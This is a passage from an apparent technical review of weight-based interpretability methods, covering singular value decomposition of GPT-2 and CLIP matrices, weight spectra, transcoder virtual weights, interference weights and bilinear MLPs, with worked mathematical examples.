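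To measure how common such themes were, Millidge and Black labelled 960 singular vectors of the MLP input matrices by hand, which took about six hours. They counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70% to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. The share of interpretable vectors rose with layer depth. Within a matrix, the first vector's top tokens were usually all very common or very rare, the next vectors were the clearest, and later ones became harder to interpret.

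Millidge and Black also had GPT-3 label the first 30 singular vectors of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2. It found themes in about 70% to 80% of them, but the share did not fall for later vectors as it had in the hand labels. They called this a major inconsistency. GPT-3 tended to produce themes even for meaningless lists of tokens, and a second prompt, which checked its answers, only partly corrected this.

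Random matrices produced no coherent lists, so the themes don't come from the unembedding alone. But they may reveal little about what the weights compute. One commenter pointed out that latent semantic analysis, an old technique that applies SVD to a table of how often words occur in documents, also gives readable topics. Some of GPT-2's token lists could similarly reflect which words tend to occur together. The method failed on QK products. Millidge and Black suggest that these often deal with syntax or position, which token lists can't express.

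A stronger test is to remove one singular component from a matrix, replacing $W$ with $W-\sigma_iu_iv_i^T$, and run the model. On a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire", removing a fire-related vector from a head in layer 22 lowered the probability of "fire" far more than removing the head's other vectors did. Removing a vector about ice raised that probability. The direction of these effects matched the token lists, but such an edit rarely changed the model's overall behavior. Millidge and Black attribute this to redundancy, because many layers seem to do similar processing.

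*The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) applied the same idea to image classifiers. Brown, a co-author, reports that the top singular vector was again the least interpretable. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, it tended to encode a texture like fur or hair, which many classes share. Other singular vectors were sometimes easier to interpret than neurons.

### How the decomposition can mix features

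When two singular values are equal, the decomposition is not unique. We can replace $u_1$ and $u_2$ with $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$, do the same to $v_1$ and $v_2$, and get the same matrix. If one original pair stood for fire and the other for law, both new pairs are mixtures of the two. The matrix determines only the plane spanned by $u_1$ and $u_2$ and the plane spanned by $v_1$ and $v_2$.

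Nearly equal values cause a similar problem, because a tiny change in the weights can turn the vectors a long way. The singular vectors of

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.01\\0.01&1\end{pmatrix}$$

differ by about 32 degrees. If the top-left entry were 2 instead of 1.01, the same change would turn them by less than 1 degree.

A commenter raised this problem because a graph in the original work seemed to show 64 nearly equal singular values. Millidge replied that the graph's scale was misleading and that the values fall roughly exponentially, with none close enough to its neighbours to explain the results. This answers the objection to the graph, but the gaps may still be small, since even a hundredfold fall over 64 vectors would leave neighbouring values only about 7% apart on average. Adding a little noise to the weights and repeating the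 decomposition would show which vectors are stable.

Superposition is a more basic obstacle, since a matrix has no more singular vectors than its rank. An OV product in GPT-2 medium has 64, even if the head handles hundreds of features. The toy model, for example, stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. If the five feature directions have equal length, the matrix that writes them has two equal singular values, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid write directions. The decomposition returns an arbitrary pair of these, which doesn't show that there are five features.

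Millidge accepted that SVD can't recover every feature in superposition. He suggested that if a network stores related features close together, a singular vector might be a useful average of them. This would fit the broad themes in the token lists, but it would also mean the vectors are too coarse for precise edits.

SVD can mix features even when there are few of them, because it forces the directions to be perpendicular. Suppose a head does just two things. It reads a fire feature $b_1$ and writes $a_1$, and it reads a law feature $b_2$ and writes $a_2$, so that

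$$W=a_1b_1^T+a_2b_2^T.$$

If all four vectors have length 1, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are perpendicular, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are 60 degrees apart, the singular values are about 1.22 and 0.71. The larger part reads $b_1+b_2$ and writes $a_1+a_2$, while the smaller reads $b_1-b_2$ and writes $a_1-a_2$, so neither part matches either feature. The larger part's token list would contain words about both fire and law, and the smaller part's would have fire words at one end and law words at the other.

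A pair of opposites such as fire and ice could also arise from two overlapping features. Millidge and Black instead suggest that the network stores opposites along one line because they seldom occur together. The token lists are consistent with both explanations. Millidge also acknowledged that the method could not rule out that the network uses directions combining several singular vectors.

A further difficulty in MLPs is that the parts don't act independently. Each singular vector of the input matrix feeds many neurons, and each neuron applies its nonlinearity to the sum of the inputs it receives. The effect of two parts together can therefore differ from the sum of their separate effects.

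### Large singular values and the choice of geometry

A large singular value shows how strongly a part would respond to its read direction, but real inputs may hardly contain that direction. Over a dataset, the average squared length of what part $i$ writes is

$$\sigma_i^2\cdot\text{mean}\big[(v_i\cdot x)^2\big].$$

A part with a singular value of 10 and a typical dot product of 0.01 writes a vector of length 0.1. A part with a singular value of 1 and a typical dot product of 1 writes a vector ten times as long.

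This problem arises because SVD measures lengths and angles with the ordinary Euclidean inner product, and so treats every input direction as equally important. Another inner product would give different singular vectors in a different order. For the same reason, rotating the residual stream does not change the singular values, but some other invertible changes of basis do.

We can instead take the geometry from data. If $C$ is the average of $xx^T$ over a set of inputs, we decompose $WC^{1/2}$ rather than $W$. The squared singular values then add up to the average squared length of the output on those inputs, so their order reflects how much each component contributes to that output. However, the method now requires data, and the directions still have to be perpendicular in the new geometry.

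Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, keep the ordinary singular vectors but use data to decide which ones matter. They decompose the QK and OV products and the MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with biases included, and give each singular vector a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1. They then train the masks to minimize

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_m)+\lambda\sum_im_i.$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions, $p_m$, are from the original model's, $p$. The second pushes masks towards zero. Masking a vector in the OV or MLP matrices replaces its signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which a small change alters the correct answer. This keeps the later layers' inputs realistic.

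One task was indirect object identification, where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With about 9% of the singular vectors, the model matched the original's predictions 77% of the time and was 70% accurate, compared with 79% for the full model. On a task about gendered pronouns, about 3% of the vectors were enough to match 86% of predictions. On a third task, where the model has to give a year later than a given one, it matched only 33% of predictions with about 5% of the vectors. Many years are correct there, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake.

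Ahmad and colleagues report that the trained masks preserved the model's predictions much better than keeping the largest singular values did. They also examined a head in layer 9 that earlier researchers had found to copy names. The largest component of its QK product mostly responds to the first token of the prompt. The seventh separates names from action words such as "went", and the 28th responds to names. The components most useful for a task can therefore rank far below the largest. But the prompts in this task contain few kinds of words, so these descriptions may not hold in ordinary text.

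In the pronoun task, some vectors have write directions that favour "he" or "she". Replacing the strength of these vectors with its average for the opposite gender reversed nearly all the model's predictions, but only when the singular values were also multiplied, in one test by 20. These vectors can control the answer, but such large changes don't show how much the model normally relies on them.

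The masks can only keep or remove singular vectors, so they can't isolate a feature that lies at an angle to them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that they have no formal reason to expect singular vectors to match separate functions. Another set of directions might reproduce the same behaviour with fewer parts.

### Matching singular vectors to concepts in CLIP

CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, allows a richer vocabulary than single tokens because its text encoder can turn any phrase into a vector. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to interpret the heads of CLIP's image encoder. Its method, SITH, decomposes the OV products in the last four layers, giving 4,096 singular vectors. It then projects the write directions into the shared space and describes each with a few entries from ConceptNet, a collection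 of about 1.35 million concepts.

Simply choosing the nearest concepts can give several versions of one idea and miss the rest. For a vector that stands for a red apple, the list might include only shades of red. SITH instead builds up a weighted sum of concepts. At each step, it takes the part of the vector that is still unexplained, $r$, and adds the concept $g$ with the highest score

$$r\cdot g+\lambda\,\text{mean}_{j\in S}(g\cdot g_j),$$

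where $S$ contains the concepts it has already chosen. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second favours concepts that fit together. After each step it recalculates the weights, none of which may be negative.

With five concepts per vector, the concepts for one vector in layer 22 included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Those for another vector, in layer 20, included "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so it appears to represent the number two.

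Gentile and colleagues measured reconstruction by the cosine similarity between each vector and its weighted sum of concepts, and had a language model rate how coherent the concepts were. Choosing the concepts nearest to each vector gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions, even when the lists were longer. A version of SITH without the second term gave good reconstructions but less coherent lists. SITH's results lay between the two. Even 50 concepts did not reconstruct every vector perfectly, and reconstruction was worse in earlier layers, where the final projection into the shared space is less suitable. Replacing the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions reduced classification accuracy only slightly.

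The descriptions can also guide edits. The Waterbirds test set shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their usual habitat, which misleads classifiers that rely on the background. A language model rated how closely each vector's concepts related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the singular values of the related vectors to zero. In a separate experiment, they strengthened or weakened each vector according to how closely its concepts matched a classification task. The table compares these edits with random ones.

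| Test | Original accuracy | SITH edit | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, overall | 73.5% | 82.7% | 72.0% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 47.9% | 70.6% | 45.1% |
| Flowers | 76.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |
| Aircraft | 36.6% | 36.9% | 36.3% |
| Textures | 50.1% | 50.9% | 49.9% |

The researchers chose the vectors by their descriptions alone, so the Waterbirds result is good evidence that the descriptions identify what the vectors do. The result is slightly better than the 81.8% overall accuracy and 68.0% worst-group accuracy they got by removing whole heads with an activation-based method. The gains on the other tasks are small.

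An attempt to remove unsafe content by editing vectors whose concepts looked unsafe was less successful. Given an unsafe image, the edited model retrieved the matching safe caption 40.4% of the time, up from 38.9% before the edit. A model trained for this purpose reached 62.3%.

Gentile and colleagues call SITH data-free, which is strictly true only of computing the singular vectors. Naming the vectors requires data because images and text occupy different regions of CLIP's shared space, and SITH corrects for this by subtracting an average image embedding computed from CC12M, a dataset of about 12 million images. It also runs the text encoder on every concept.

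*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026) applies SVD to the MLPs of the GPT-2 family. It treats each rank-one part as a detector of input patterns joined to an effector that influences the output, and measures how much each part contributes to a prediction. It reports finding the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary model, such as a sparse autoencoder. The method is fast and works on the original weights, which are both advantages. But any complete SVD reproduces its matrix exactly, even if its parts mix unrelated concepts such as fire and law, so reproducing the weights doesn't show that the parts are the right ones.

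### Reading the spectrum

Another line of research ignores what the singular vectors mean and studies only the singular values, known together as the spectrum. Random matrix theory predicts what the spectrum of an untrained matrix looks like. If a large $m\times n$ matrix, with $m\le n$, has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, nearly all its singular values lie between

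$$s\sqrt n\,\big(1-\sqrt{m/n}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt n\,\big(1+\sqrt{m/n}\big).$$

The distribution between these limits is called the Marchenko-Pastur law. For an MLP matrix with four neurons per stream dimension, the limits are 0.5 and 1.5 times $s\sqrt n$, so training can push singular values below the lower limit or above the upper one. For a square matrix, the lower limit is zero, so training can push them only above the upper limit.

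Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared this prediction with the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. Query matrices had many singular values above the upper limit, while attention output matrices were mostly close to the random prediction. Several MLP matrices had singular values both above the upper limit and below the lower one.

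To check whether these departures reflect learning, Staats and colleagues ran the models on text, found the main directions in which each layer's inputs vary, and compared each read direction with the closest input direction. In an MLP matrix of BERT, vectors at both ends of the spectrum had overlaps above 0.5. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the best match would typically be about 0.12. Vectors within the random range overlapped much less than those at the ends. The weights alone were thus enough to identify which parts of the matrix had adapted to the data, although confirming this required activations.

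They then removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from every matrix of one type in Pythia. Removing the largest tenth always did serious damage. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth also did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. A direction with a small singular value can still matter if the input along it is large, so small singular values aren't safe to discard as noise.

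Staats and colleagues also argue that small singular values become important through fine-tuning. Removing the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions hardly changed its accuracy, while removing the smallest tenth after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. But fine-tuning after the removal can also repair the damage, so this comparison doesn't establish that the small values were unimportant before fine-tuning.

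A matrix with a random-looking spectrum can still be important. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. It reached 46% accuracy, but fell to chance when they removed singular values making up 80% of the total in those layers. The same removal lowered a fully trained network's accuracy from 53.5% to about 50%. The later layers of the frozen network had apparently learned to depend on details of the random matrices.

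The software tool WeightWatcher uses spectra to estimate how well a whole network generalizes, without training or test data. It grew out of work by Martin and Mahoney, who applied random matrix theory to trained image classifiers. With Peng, they suggested in 2021 that large outliers in the spectrum are a sign of well-trained matrices. The tool can help compare models whose training data is unavailable, but it doesn't reveal what a network has learned.

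The link between spectra and generalization must also depend on how people usually train networks. Symmetries such as rescaling ReLU neurons change the spectra of individual weight matrices, so they can change a model's spectral score without affecting its performance.

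## Weights between learned features, and the problem of interference

Unlike singular value decomposition, a transcoder can separate features in superposition, because it has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions. Once it has learned these features from activations, the connections between them depend only on fixed vectors.

### From a transcoder to virtual weights

Each transcoder feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which writes to it. On a stream vector $x$, the feature's activation is

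$$a_i=\sigma(e_i\cdot x+b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is a bias and $\sigma$ sets values below a threshold to zero. The transcoder approximates the MLP's output by adding up $a_id_i$ over all its features.

If feature $i$ is in an earlier layer than feature $j$, it adds $a_i\,(e_j\cdot d_i)$ to the input of feature $j$. The activation $a_i$ depends on the text, but the dot product $e_j\cdot d_i$, called the virtual weight from $i$ to $j$, is fixed. With $d_i=(2,1)$ and $e_j=(1,-0.5)$, the virtual weight is 1.5, so an activation of 4 raises the input of feature $j$ by 6.

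For a path through an attention head, we put the head's OV product between the two vectors to get $e_j^TW_OW_Vd_i$. The contribution also depends on how strongly the head attends to the position of feature $i$. At the ends of the network, we find a feature's connections to tokens and logits by projecting its encoder and decoder vectors onto the vocabulary.

### Describing a feature from its weights

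Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use virtual weights to describe what a feature responds to. Their method, WeightLens, works through a model layer by layer:

1. It projects the feature's encoder vector onto the token embeddings and keeps the tokens whose scores stand out, by at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations depending on the model. It can also project the decoder vector onto the unembedding to list the tokens that the feature promotes.
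2. It calculates the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers. If a weight stands out by 3 standard deviations, WeightLens adds the tokens that describe the earlier feature to its list of candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token by itself and keeps only those that activate the feature.

One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "all". When its encoder vector is projected onto the vocabulary, the highest-scoring tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. But it also has a very large virtual weight from a feature in layer 18, whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". This connection therefore shows what the layer 20 feature responds to when vocabulary projection fails to.

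Other large connections are misleading. For example, a feature for insects that live on plants has a large weight from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. The third step removes such candidates, but it can also remove too much. A feature for Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib has a large weight from a feature for "plots" and "plotted", but WeightLens discards these words because they don't activate the matplotlib feature outside code. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature.

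Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens descriptions with two sets that language models wrote from text that activates the features. One set came from Neuronpedia, a public website about model features, and the other from the MaxAct* method. Clarity measures whether a language model can use the description to write text that activates the feature. Responsiveness measures whether the feature activates more strongly on existing text that fits the description, and purity measures whether it activates mainly on such text. The table gives averages over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B, with about 250 features per layer.

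| Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

WeightLens descriptions are clearer but less complete, which fits the matplotlib example. The third step partly guarantees their clarity, because it has already confirmed that the listed tokens activate the feature. A comparison with running every token in the vocabulary through the model would show how much the weights contribute beyond this check. A fourth measure, which tests whether changing the feature changes the model's output as described, averaged only about 0.04 for all three sets. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy between features.

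WeightLens found confirmed descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. It works best on features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, because information about context reaches a feature through attention, which a test on a single token leaves out. In Gemma and Llama, the share of features with confirmed descriptions falls in the middle layers, where many features respond only in specific contexts. Activation-based descriptions also scored poorly on the features that WeightLens couldn't describe.

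WeightLens needs no dataset or language model to write its descriptions, but it needs a trained transcoder and some forward passes. Without the forward passes, it couldn't distinguish the connection between the two "all" features from the one between the features for insects and FAQ pages.

### Why unrelated features have large weights between them

Unrelated features can have large virtual weights between them because all connections pass through the same narrow residual stream. If the stream has $d$ dimensions, a table of direct virtual weights has a rank of at most $d$, however many features it covers. The connections that would be most useful may form a table with a much higher rank, which the network can only approximate. Researchers call this weight superposition.

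The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows the effect. Suppose the network only has to copy each feature. The ideal table has 1s on the diagonal, 0s elsewhere, and rank 5. If the columns of $W$ are the feature directions, each with length 1, the actual table is $U=W^TW$, which has rank 2. Each row of $U$ contains one 1, two entries of about 0.31 and two of about $-0.81$. Only the 1s are useful. The rest are interference weights, and the negative ones are nearly as large in magnitude as the useful ones.

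Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied larger versions of this model in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In one experiment, they trained two models from different random seeds to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. The weights from each feature to itself were clearly positive in both models, but the weights between different features in one model were unrelated to those in the second. An earlier comparison of two one-layer language models had shown a similar pattern in the weights from features to logits.

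In this experiment, one could remove most interference by ignoring small weights. To study a harder case, Olah and colleagues trained models to imitate a calculation with known weights,

$$y=\text{ReLU}(Ax+v),$$

where $A$ is a sparse random matrix and $v$ a constant vector. The models had to pass 128 features through 16 dimensions. Many interference weights were now as large as real ones, so no cutoff on size could separate them. The weights of some features in language models overlap in the same way.

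Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference. One compares each weight with the weight the network would ideally have if it didn't need superposition:

$$U_{ij}=U_{ij}^{\text{ideal}}+U_{ij}^{\text{interference}}.$$

The other removes a weight and measures the change in loss:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij})=L(\text{without }U_{ij})-L(\text{with }U_{ij}).$$

A weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same. The definitions can give different results for the same weight. If the ideal weight is 1 and the actual weight is 0.8, subtracting the ideal from the actual gives interference of $-0.2$. But if removing the actual weight raises the loss, the whole 0.8 counts as real under the removal test.

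The subtraction definition also requires an ideal weight, which may be hard to find. Olah and colleagues conclude that the weights of a compressed network may not be the sum of the weights of all its circuits, although parameter decomposition treats them that way. Suppose a network has to double two features and stores both in one dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but adding a weight of 2 for each circuit would give 4.

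Both definitions are impractical for large models. A transcoder with ten million features has about $10^{14}$ feature pairs, and the removal test would need a separate measurement for each. Olah and colleagues therefore compared measures that require less computation, such as the size of a weight and how often it has an effect. These measures looked much more promising when judged by how much of the useful effect on the loss they preserved than by how many real weights they found.

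Olah and colleagues suspect that interference weights can be ignored when checking whether a model's goals are aligned with those of its developers, because training does not favor these weights. However, one hypothesis is that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Such an input could activate features that rarely occur together in ordinary text, so a connection that is harmless in training could affect the output. An analysis meant to defend a model against attack should therefore include interference weights. Olah and colleagues describe all these ideas as preliminary and have low confidence in them.

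### Discounting weights with data

Interference also appears to affect much larger models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* mentions earlier work on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which many virtual weights joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens of text. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because the features might be active together in rarer text.

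We can discount such connections by multiplying each virtual weight by a statistic from data. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, its expected residual attribution is

$$V_{ij}\;\text{mean}\big[a_i\,\mathbf 1(a_j>0)\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1(a_j>0)$ is 1 when feature $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. A virtual weight of 5 between features that are never active together gets a score of 0. Now consider a weight of 0.1 whose source has an activation of 4 on the 1% of tokens where both features are active, and is otherwise inactive. It scores $0.1\times4\times0.01=0.004$, so it ranks higher despite being 50 times smaller. A second version gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

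$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\text{mean}[a_ia_j]}{\text{mean}[a_j]}.$$

Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that this version's results often differ greatly from the original virtual weights and depend on the chosen text. Both versions also miss inhibition. If a large negative weight always prevents feature $j$ from activating when feature $i$ is active, the two are never active together, so the weight gets a score of zero even though it may be essential to how the network works.

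### A one-layer model written out as virtual weights

To find interference in a trained language model, we need to know how each weight affects the loss. *Characterizing interference weights* measures this in its one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons. The model has no normalization, so the products along its paths are exact. Its inputs are 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 possible positions, and the transcoder has 4,096 features. The researchers multiplied out every connection between these inputs, the features and the logits. In the table, $W_{EP}$ contains the token and position embeddings, the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the encoder vectors, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the decoder vectors.

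| Connection | Product | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logits | $W_UW_{EP}$ | 21.0 million |
| Input to features | $W_{\text{enc}}W_{EP}$ | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | $W_UW_{\text{dec}}$ | 16.8 million |
| Input to logits through attention | $W_UW_OW_VW_{EP}$, per head | 83.9 million |
| Input to features through attention | $W_{\text{enc}}W_OW_VW_{EP}$, per head | 83.9 million |
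| Attention scores | $W_{EP}^TW_Q^TW_KW_{EP}$, per head | 104.9 million |

The model's 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million virtual weights. These weights, together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, reproduce the transformer's output exactly. But removing one virtual weight from the expanded model has no equivalent edit in the original transformer, where changing a matrix entry would alter many virtual weights at once.

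The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" goes to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Because this path runs straight from the input tokens to the logits, a poorly trained transcoder can't have caused the connection.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The researchers give each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

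$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,\text{mean}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ contains the weight's contribution to each logit, and $\text{Var}_p(a)$ is the variance of those contributions when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability $p$. If a weight raises all logits equally, the variance is zero, which is correct because such a change doesn't affect the softmax output. The formula is a second-order approximation, based on Fisher information, to the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. The researchers averaged it over about 537 million tokens.

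For a weight that affects only the logit of token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\text{mean}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source. Suppose $s=1$. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.001 scores about 0.0045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.125. The smaller weight has about 28 times the effect because its token is a plausible prediction.

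For each weight that targets a feature, the researchers calculate what the feature's activation would be without that weight. This calculation therefore counts inhibition that keeps the feature from activating, which expected residual attribution leaves out.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove a weight, so a negative value means the weight is harmful. If the weight affects only the logit of token $j$ and the correct next token is $t$, helpfulness is

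$$\text{mean}\Big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)+sw\,\mathbf 1(j=t)\Big].$$

For a positive weight, the first term is always negative when the source is active, because raising one token's logit takes probability from the others. The second term is positive only when $j$ is the correct token. Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, the second term is zero for this weight, and the weight can only make the predictions worse. It does little harm, because its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Making this weight large would not by itself have improved predictions during training, which suggests it is a side effect of other connections that share the same dimensions.

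Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second. Both are plausible endings, and "T" follows "IN" more often. The other top tokens are also in capitals, which fits the contexts where "IN" tends to occur.

### When large weights are useful

A large weight can be functional or it can be interference, and its size is not enough to tell which. One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest positive weights to a full stop used in East Asian writing and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are very helpful, and the feature's largest negative weights sensibly suppress tokens such as "European". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights favour Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves the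 misleading tokens down this feature's list, though some harmful weights remain among the effective ones.

A third feature, which activates mainly on line breaks within computer code, shows that large weights can also cancel out. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions are almost equal and opposite. Their sum is nearly constant and reaches at most about 30% of what the feature needs to activate. Looking only at the largest weights could therefore wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position.

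The most effective direct weights to this feature are negative weights from whitespace tokens and a weak positive weight from the line break. Attention helps explain them. Line breaks and other whitespace tokens both attend to earlier code, which pushes the feature towards activating, and the negative weights keep it mostly inactive on whitespace other than line breaks. Someone looking only for large positive weights would miss this mechanism.

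To check whether these patterns hold more widely, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six types of connection, using a billion tokens. Weights with low effectiveness had almost no effect on the loss. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, while the most effective were all helpful. In every type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense, because training puts much more pressure on weights that strongly affect the output.

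### How many weights remain

If interference made up most of the 331 million virtual weights, removing it could leave a small network that people could read. The researchers removed weights in order of effectiveness, lowest first, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms. The full model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among all tokens.

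Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 (reported as 0.1), about 1.4% of the model's total improvement over uniform guessing. Removing weights by size raised the loss much more overall. Even with 85% removed, about 50 million virtual weights remain, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. With 1% left, close to that parameter count, the model performed much worse.

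A better measure of importance might allow more weights to be removed, but probably not enough. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Even counting only those whose helpfulness is statistically distinguishable from zero, the full model would have tens of millions of helpful weights. A less strict approach is to keep only the weights that account for most of the total helpfulness. An estimated 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of it, and 13.6% for 99%. The smaller share is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and the effect of removing many together could be different.

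Although 8 million weights may be easier to interpret than the original 2.9 million parameters, they are still far too many to read one by one. The researchers think the problem is mainly their choice of basis. If thousands of tokens behave alike because they share a language or part of speech, a basis of tokens needs a separate weight for each, while a basis of those categories might need only a few. Some of their transcoder features also respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads may mix functions too. But the experiment can't rule out the possibility that the model's calculation has no sparse description in any basis.

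The transformer was also still improving when its training ended. In the toy models of Olah and colleagues, interference weights became more structured with longer training, so the proportions in a fully trained model might differ. Measuring these proportions in a large model would be much harder, because calculating effectiveness for weights inside the network takes a lot of compute, and calculating helpfulness takes even more. Another option is to train a network with few nonzero weights from the start.

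## Architectures built so that their weights can be read

Ordinary transformers are hard to read from their weights partly because each MLP contains a nonlinearity, and partly because almost every weight is nonzero, so every component connects to almost every other. Researchers have designed networks that avoid one problem or the other. A bilinear MLP replaces the nonlinearity with a multiplication, and a weight-sparse transformer has nearly all its weights set to zero.

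### Bilinear layers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied gated MLPs without the nonlinear function, a design that Lee Sharkey had proposed in 2023 as easier to interpret. The hidden neurons compute

$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx),$$

and a matrix $P$ writes the result to the residual stream. Both $Wx$ and $Vx$ are linear in $x$, but their product is not, since doubling $x$ multiplies $g(x)$ by four.

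If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the rows of $W$ and $V$ that belong to neuron $a$, the neuron computes

$$(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)=x^Tw_av_a^Tx.$$

To find how much the layer writes along some output direction $u$, we add up the neurons, each weighted by its effect $c_a$ on that direction, which is entry $a$ of $P^Tu$:

$$u\cdot Pg(x)=x^TQx,\qquad Q=\sum_ac_aw_av_a^T.$$

The matrix $Q$ is called the interaction matrix. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight on the product $x_ix_j$. We can calculate $Q$ without any data, and it gives the exact output for every input.

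Only part of $Q$ matters. We can write it as $S+A$, where $S=\frac12(Q+Q^T)$ is symmetric and $A=\frac12(Q-Q^T)$ satisfies $A^T=-A$. Since $x^TAx$ is a single number, it equals its own transpose, so

$$x^TAx=x^TA^Tx=-x^TAx=0.$$

We can therefore replace $Q$ with $S$. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$, which we can take to have length 1. The output along $u$ becomes

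$$x^TSx=\sum_i\lambda_i(q_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector contributes separately, raising the output if its eigenvalue is positive and lowering it if the eigenvalue is negative. An input and its negative have the same effect because the input's projection onto each eigenvector is squared.

For a two-dimensional example, take one neuron with $w=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$, which multiplies the two input coordinates. Then

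$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $S$ are $\frac12$ and $-\frac12$, with eigenvectors along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

For the input $(1,0)$ the two terms are $\frac14$ and $-\frac14$, which cancel. For $(1,1)$ they are 1 and 0. The neuron therefore acts as an AND gate, but neither eigenvector corresponds to a single input coordinate, and we have to look at both eigenvectors to recognize the gate. Like singular vectors, eigenvectors can mix features because they have to be perpendicular.

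Reordering the neurons leaves $S$ the same, as does swapping $w_a$ with $v_a$, or multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it. More generally, two bilinear layers that compute the same function have the same $S$ for each output direction, because a quadratic function determines its symmetric matrix. However, the residual stream can still be rotated, and the eigenvectors rotate with it. A bilinear layer's weights give the exact interactions between inputs, but a reader still has to find out what the input and output directions represent.

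### Eigenvectors in image classifiers

In a small image classifier, the input pixels and output classes both have known meanings. Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They calculated an interaction matrix for each class and displayed its eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors mostly detected signs of other digits. For trousers, the top eigenvector detected the gap between the legs.

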